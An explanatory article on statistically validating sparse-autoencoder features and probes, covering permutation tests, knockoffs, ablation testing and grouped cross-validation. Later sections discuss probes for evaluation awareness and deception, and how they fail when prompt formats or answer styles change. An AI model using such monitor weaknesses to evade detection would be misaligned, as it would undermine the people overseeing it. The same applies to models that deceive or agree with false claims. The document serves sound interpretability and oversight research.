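Permutation tests account for the actual correlations between units, so they don't need a worst-case assumption about them. A researcher first computes the difference in mean activity between positive and negative transcripts for every unit. She then shuffles the labels, leaving each transcript's features intact, recomputes the differences and records the largest. After many shuffles, she knows how large the largest difference tends to be when the labels carry no information. A unit passes if its difference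 under the real labels exceeds 95 per cent of these shuffled maximums.

Ten near-copies of a unit rise and fall together in every shuffle, so they add little more to the maximum than one unit would. If 16,384 correlated units behaved like 1,200 independent ones, the threshold would fall from about 4.7 standard errors to 4.1. Units with a larger spread tend to dominate the maximum, so it is better to divide each difference by its standard error before taking the maximum.

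In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) applied this test to about 32,000 units in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. They compared 1,633 answers to introspective questions that used words such as "consciousness" with 1,994 answers to practical requests such as recipes. The largest real difference exceeded the largest difference in each of the 200 shuffles, so p < 0.005.

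This result is weaker than it looks. We should expect at least one unit to distinguish talk of consciousness from instructions for tomato soup. The answers also came from only 20 prompts of each kind, with 100 answers per prompt. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so shuffling individual answers produces differences that are too small. Shuffling prompts, with each prompt's answers kept together, would be a fairer test.

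Shuffled labels are only one possible baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports that probes and SAEs can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. A unit in such a network can have a real correlation with a label because the network still passes on information about its input. Such a unit would pass a permutation test, so researchers who make claims about what a model has learned need to compare it with an untrained one.

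### A framework for on-off features

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a method designed for hundreds or thousands of texts and tens of thousands of SAE units, which is close to the researcher's situation. The method codes each unit as 1 if it is active on any token of a text and 0 otherwise. It then computes a test statistic for each unit, such as the difference between two groups of texts in the share where the unit is active.

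Carlson's method controls the probability of making k or more false discoveries. For example, with k = 5 and a limit of 5 per cent, at least 95 per cent of studies would have four false discoveries or fewer. This limits how often a list contains too many false discoveries, whereas controlling the false discovery rate limits only the average proportion that are false. The guarantee holds under any dependence between units, and resampling the data makes the test less strict than a worst-case correction. Carlson applied the method to two existing economics studies. He also suggests that researchers name their SAE before the analysis, so that they can't try several and report the most convenient one.

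The guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of texts grows. It may be unreliable for a unit active on only three of 100 transcripts. The on-off coding also suits short survey answers better than long conversations. A unit that activates at random on one token in 1,000 would count as present in 86 per cent of transcripts with 2,000 tokens, but in only 18 per cent of those with 200. If false agreement is more common in long conversations, many irrelevant units would seem to predict it.

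### Knockoffs

Knockoffs address the problem of near-copies, because they test whether a feature adds information to all the others. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE units in four steps:

1. For each unit, generate an artificial twin that has the same correlations with the other units as the original but is made without using the labels.
2. Fit a lasso-penalised logistic probe on the units and their twins together.
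3. For each unit, subtract the size of the twin's coefficient from the size of the unit's own. Call the result W.
4. Select the units with W of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which (1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most q.

If a unit adds nothing to the others, it is interchangeable with its twin, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative values therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

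The 1 in the formula means that any list must contain at least 1/q units, which is 10 at a target of 10 per cent and 20 at 5 per cent. If a behaviour depends on five units, knockoffs will usually select nothing, however strong the five effects are.

Enkhbayar used the small language model Pythia-70M and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. He kept the 512 SAE units with the highest average activity, out of 32,768, because estimating the correlations requires more sentences than units. With a target of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 of the 512.

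Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of these units carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But a unit can also fail the test because its effect is small, so failing doesn't show that it is irrelevant. The results suggest that more than a quarter of the units matter. W was positive for 332 units and zero or negative for 180. If irrelevant units are equally likely to have positive and negative values, at most about 180 of the positive ones are irrelevant, which leaves at least about 150 with real effects. Enkhbayar also describes the units with the most negative W as misleading, but the method treats such values as due to chance.

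The guarantee depends on the twins being realistic enough to be interchangeable with the real units. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the real units. But one of his top ten units was active on only 5 per cent of the sentences and exactly zero on the other 3,900 or so. A twin drawn from a normal distribution is almost never exactly zero and often takes negative values, so it is easy to tell from the original.

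With thousands of sentences this may do little harm, because a linear probe depends mostly on means and covariances, which the twins match. The risk is greater when units are related nonlinearly. Suppose unit A affects the label only by being active or not, and unit B has no effect but is active only when A is very strongly active. A linear probe overestimates the effect of strong activity in A, and a coefficient on B can correct the error. B's twin has the right correlation with A, but its high values aren't confined to the sentences where A is strongest, so it corrects the error less well. W for B will then tend to be positive, and the method may select B even though it has no effect on the label.

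Nearly identical units also reduce power in this construction. A single number determines how far all 512 twins can differ from their originals, and it can't exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If two units are almost identical, that eigenvalue is close to zero, so every twin becomes nearly a copy of its original.

A researcher could fix some of these problems. Making the twins requires no labels, so she could use tens of thousands of unlabelled transcripts to learn a distribution that includes the zeros. She could also repeat the analysis with new random twins and keep the units selected most often, whereas Enkhbayar ran it only once. Neither step would help much with 200 labels, because the lasso would still have to find the effects from those labels.

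### Testing features by removing them

If a computer can measure the behaviour, a researcher can switch a unit off and see whether the behaviour changes. In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera tests each unit with a series of these ablations, and the researcher can stop at any point.

The test resembles a series of bets against the claim that the unit is unnecessary. In a simple example, the researcher starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever removing the unit makes the output worse and by 0.5 whenever it makes the output better. If the unit is unnecessary and the two outcomes are equally likely, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A large stake is therefore evidence against the claim, no matter when the researcher stops testing.

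To control the false discovery rate over K units at level α, the procedure ranks the stakes from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th stake is at least K/(αk). With 89 units and α = 5 per cent, making six discoveries requires six units with stakes of at least about 297. In the simple example, a unit's stake would typically reach that level after about 44 ablations if removing the unit made the output worse three times out of four.

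Khera tested 89 candidate units in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must work out which person in a sentence receives something. The procedure selected six, and five had published interpretations that fitted the task. Knockoffs with normal twins selected none on the same data, but this comparison may be weak evidence about the normal assumption. If the knockoffs had the same 5 per cent target, they could only have selected either at least 20 units or none, so with about six real effects they would nearly always have selected none.

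Knockoffs test whether a unit helps predict a label, while ablation tests whether the model needs the unit. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients generally can't determine the effect of changing a unit. An intervention can move activations in directions in which they don't vary across natural prompts, and data from those prompts then can't show how the model would respond.

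In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the unit that a statistical test ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. This example was chosen after the results were known, but the overall pattern was similar. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a prediction from the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with its activations) had the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the single-unit removals that had any effect. A probe's prediction had the right sign for 17 to 35 per cent. The probe may have scored low partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for units active only on earlier tokens.

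Gradients require an output that a computer can calculate, such as the probability of a particular word. A label such as "agreed with a false claim" comes from a person reading a whole transcript, so the researcher would first have to find a computable substitute and check that it matches the labels.

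## Whether the estimated effects hold outside the sample

Penalties, nested cross-validation and significance tests protect against random noise in the labels, but they all assume that new transcripts come from the same population as the labelled ones. They do not help if the behaviour in the sample always occurs with something else, such as a prompt template, a topic or a certain length. A probe that detects the template then scores as well as one that detects the behaviour.

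### A well-tuned probe that fails on a new template

Suppose a researcher has 200 transcripts. The 100 in which the model agreed with a false claim all come from a quiz template, and the other 100 come from a chat template. A feature that responds to false agreement averages 1 higher in the quiz transcripts than in the chat transcripts, and a feature that responds to the quiz format averages 4 higher. Within each class, the two features are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.

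A ridge probe on these features gives the format feature about four times the weight of the agreement feature, whatever the penalty. The probe's cross-validated accuracy is about 98 per cent, with an AUC of 0.998. On essays, where the format feature stays at its chat level, the AUC falls to 0.57, and the probe flags only about 3 per cent of the essays that agree with a false claim.

A probe on the agreement feature alone would have an AUC of 0.76 on both the old and the new transcripts, but cross-validation would not select it because the other probe scores higher. The lasso does even worse, because a strong penalty drops the agreement feature first. Standardising the features and using a strong penalty would bring the two weights closer together, but cross-validated accuracy would fall to about 96 per cent, so tuning would not select that penalty either. More transcripts from the same two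 templates would make the estimated weights more precise without correcting them.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found this failure in probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested. She matched benchmark questions and users' chat messages for length, then trained a ridge-penalised logistic probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell them apart. She then had another model rewrite chat messages as benchmark-style questions.

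| Share classified as a test | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Chat messages | Chat messages in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Rewriting the chat messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe seems to respond to layout rather than style. Training on all four kinds of text removed most of the errors, but Devbunova tested that probe on texts from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise the sources instead of the idea of a test.

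### Splitting by template

The simplest check is to keep all transcripts from one template, topic or source in the same fold. With five templates, each template is one fold. In the quiz and chat example she couldn't do this, because leaving out either template removes one of the classes, and that would be enough to alert her to the problem.

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) uses an example of four people to explain the danger of random splits. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed barely predicts the disease in a new person. But if each person contributes ten records and the records are split at random, a classifier can identify each person by their speed and get every diagnosis right.

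They found the same effect in phone-sensor data from people doing six activities. With only two people, the error rate was 2 per cent when they split the records at random and 27 per cent when they trained the model on one person's records and tested it on the other's. With 30 people, the figures were about 2 and 7 per cent. Almost half of the clinical studies they reviewed had used random splits.

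Probing studies can have this problem when they compare different versions of a model. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) trained probes to identify the concept that each of 20 fine-tuned models was hiding. The probes did well, but activations from the same model appeared in both the training and test folds, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have recognised individual models.

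Transcripts from one template also carry less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If each template supplies m transcripts and the outcomes within a template have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of transcripts is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses this relationship to calculate how many ratings a comparison of language models needs. The table applies the same relationship to transcripts.

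| Correlation within a template | 200 transcripts, 5 templates | 2,000 transcripts, 5 templates | 200 transcripts, 50 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68 | 95 | 174 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 49 | 154 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |

If transcripts from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, an accuracy of 80 per cent on 200 transcripts from five templates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 if the transcripts were independent. Ten times as many transcripts from the same templates would hardly reduce it. When a feature takes only one value per template, its effect is in practice estimated from five data points. The loss of precision is much smaller for features that vary freely within templates.

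Adjusting standard errors for clustering by source matters only when examples share a source and the researcher wants to generalise beyond the sources she has. In the preference data that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examined, people rarely reused prompts, and adjusting for shared prompts left the standard errors almost unchanged. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) points out that the usual adjustment assumes the population contains groups missing from the sample. A researcher who cares only about the five templates in her sample therefore doesn't need it.

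Grouped splits also have weaknesses. With few groups, the training and test sets can differ a lot by chance. For this reason, *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, a study of 24 minipigs with three samples each, reports results from both random and grouped splits, and treats the random results as too optimistic and the grouped results as too pessimistic. Grouped scores can also be too high because, according to *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, developers who have seen all the data tend to adjust their methods to it, even if the algorithm never trains on the test group.

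### Control tasks

Another check is to train the same kind of probe on labels that carry no real information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this idea for probes that predict a word's part of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags.

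A linear probe was 97.2 per cent accurate on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network could memorise almost any tags, so its high accuracy on the real ones was much weaker evidence about ELMo.

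*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are trivial and unlike real language because they always give a word the same tag, whereas an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights. This accuracy therefore depends on how easily the representation identifies words, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

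That second objection matters less to a researcher worried about templates, since she wants to know how easily they can be identified from the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls that she could adapt. Its probes predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a chain of reasoning, and a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels within each position, which preserves the position's success rate. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

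If random labels are assigned to templates instead of positions, a high score would show that the probe can identify templates. If a probe trained on the real labels does no better than one trained on labels shuffled within each template, it has learned nothing about the behaviour beyond how common it is in each template.

### Nuisance predictors

A researcher can also test suspected shortcuts by predicting the labels from length, topic or word counts, without using the model's activations. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, did this for 400 texts that several studies have used to measure whether models recognise tests. The counts of 725 different words separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, even though he kept repeated texts in the same fold. Length alone gave 0.595. A high probe score on these texts is therefore weak evidence that the model represents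 being tested.

Subtracting the nuisance predictor's accuracy from the probe's and treating the rest as real can be badly misleading, as *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows. Braun wanted to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions during training by testing whether a probe could separate them from unseen questions better than surface features could. He simulated activations, with 96 features in each of 12 layers, for a model that had no memory of any question. The two sets of questions differed only on the surface.

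His first statistic was the largest gap, over all layers, between the probe's accuracy and the control's. It gave a false positive in 3 per cent of runs with 96 predictors in the control and in 98.8 per cent with 1,200. The larger control had more coefficients to estimate from the same questions, so its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 per cent and the gap widened, although the model had not changed. Without any control, every run gave a false positive.

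Braun then compared layers with each other, so that the control's accuracy cancelled out. This works only if surface differences are equally easy to read at every layer, so he added a correction estimated from questions the model had not seen. The corrected test did well in simulations, but on real models the correction varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation the test allowed for. Including this extra uncertainty raised the p-value of his only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and he found no contamination. The paper has a single author and its results need replication, but anyone can use a simulation to check the basic point about the size of the control.

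A simpler option for known templates is to give each one its own unpenalised intercept. The other coefficients then depend only on differences within templates. This fails if a template contains only one class, and it doesn't help with shortcuts the researcher hasn't thought of.

### Deception probes and the choice of prompt

A deception probe's performance can depend heavily on its training prompts. Researchers often make the training data by telling a model to be honest in some prompts and deceptive in others. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026), probes trained this way on four Gemma 3 models had AUCs of at least 0.998 on similar test data. When the models answered in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's, the average AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.76.

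Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data for two of the models. On the four styles left out of training, the AUC averaged 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The larger model's earlier AUC of 0.49 came from a different layer. At the new layer, the probe trained without the added styles already had an AUC of 0.921, so the varied training data raised it by only about 0.06.

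The labels were also confounded. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have given a correct answer despite its instructions. The probes distinguished these examples from honest answers just as accurately as they distinguished successful lies, so they may be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in the performance of 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The choice of layer explained 2.7 per cent, and the choice of training facts explained 2.5 per cent. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0 per cent. These shares depend on the options compared. Natarajan and colleagues wrote dozens of deliberately different prompt pairs, including some about jokes and role play, but tried only three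 layers on Gemma.

The effect on a single test could still be large. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard prompts gave an AUC of 0.374, worse than guessing, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues picked the better prompts using the test results, so 0.697 is a somewhat optimistic estimate. Probes trained on part of the test data had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of ten data sets, so a high score of this kind is weak evidence that a probe will detect new kinds of deception.

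Noël's experiment shows why more transcripts don't solve this problem. He placed the same tasks inside 36 combinations of prompts and computed a difference-of-means direction for each combination. Directions from the same prompts but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different prompts. Whether the score rose or fell with model size depended on the prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of the comparison between models would rise from 0.018 to only 0.021 with unlimited tasks, but to 0.54 with unlimited prompts. These figures are rough because they come from four models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that adding an unrelated prompt changed the direction of a probe for true statements in most layers.

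### Regression effects and causal effects

A coefficient that holds across templates still may not be a causal effect. The coefficient compares different transcripts that differ in a feature, whereas a causal effect is the change in the model's behavior when the feature is changed on the same input. For example, a long conversation might activate a unit and also make false agreement more likely, without the unit contributing to the agreement.

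The feature may also be a result of the behaviour. An activation at the end of a response comes after the model has agreed with the false claim, so it may only reflect that agreement. Braun avoids a similar problem by reading activations only before the answer begins.

Changing the feature inside the running model gives more direct evidence. Ablating an SAE unit, which means subtracting its contribution fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the activation, tests whether the behaviour depends on the unit's normal activity. Adding a multiple of dᵢ tests whether more of the feature can produce the behaviour. If other units carry the same information, ablation may change nothing even though adding the feature has a strong effect. A large addition can push the activation far outside its normal range, so the researcher should compare its effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length.

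A probe's accuracy is some guide to how much its direction will change a model's behaviour. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a direction from a ridge probe with about 72 per cent validation accuracy changed a model's truthfulness more than a direction from a clustering method with 56 per cent. But Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept was not the best for changing behaviour. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) studies how a model encodes a concept by tracing the features that produce the signal a probe detects.

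Small effects are also very hard to confirm by ablating one unit at a time. Suppose a model agrees with false claims in half of its responses, and 100 units each contribute 0.3 percentage points to that rate. Detecting the effect of one unit with 80 per cent power would take about 440,000 responses with the unit and as many without it. If the effects add up, ablating all 100 units would lower the rate from 50 to 20 per cent, and about 40 responses with the units and 40 without them would be enough to detect the drop. Sequential tests would still need many more responses for one unit than for all 100, because evidence for a tiny effect accumulates slowly.

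The joint test doesn't show which of the 100 units matter. Removing that many units might also damage the model in general, so the researcher should ablate random sets of units with similar activity for comparison. If the behaviour is measured on a continuous scale, far fewer runs are enough.

### When prediction is enough

Some researchers reply that a probe can be useful even if its estimated effects are wrong. A monitor that picks transcripts for people to read only has to rank new transcripts well, and it can do that with a feature that merely accompanies the behaviour. Kumar suggests that a probe that detects instructions to deceive could serve as a warning even when the model's answer is correct.

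This is a good argument as long as the association holds wherever the monitor is used, so the test should match the intended use. Saeb and colleagues recommend testing on new people if a classifier will diagnose new patients, but on later records from the same people if it will follow patients it was trained on. A monitor for one fixed template can be tested on later transcripts from that template, while a monitor for any conversation should be tested on templates and topics that were absent from training. After deployment, people should also periodically label a random sample of transcripts, including ones the monitor didn't flag, because a change to the product's prompt could break the association without causing a visible error.
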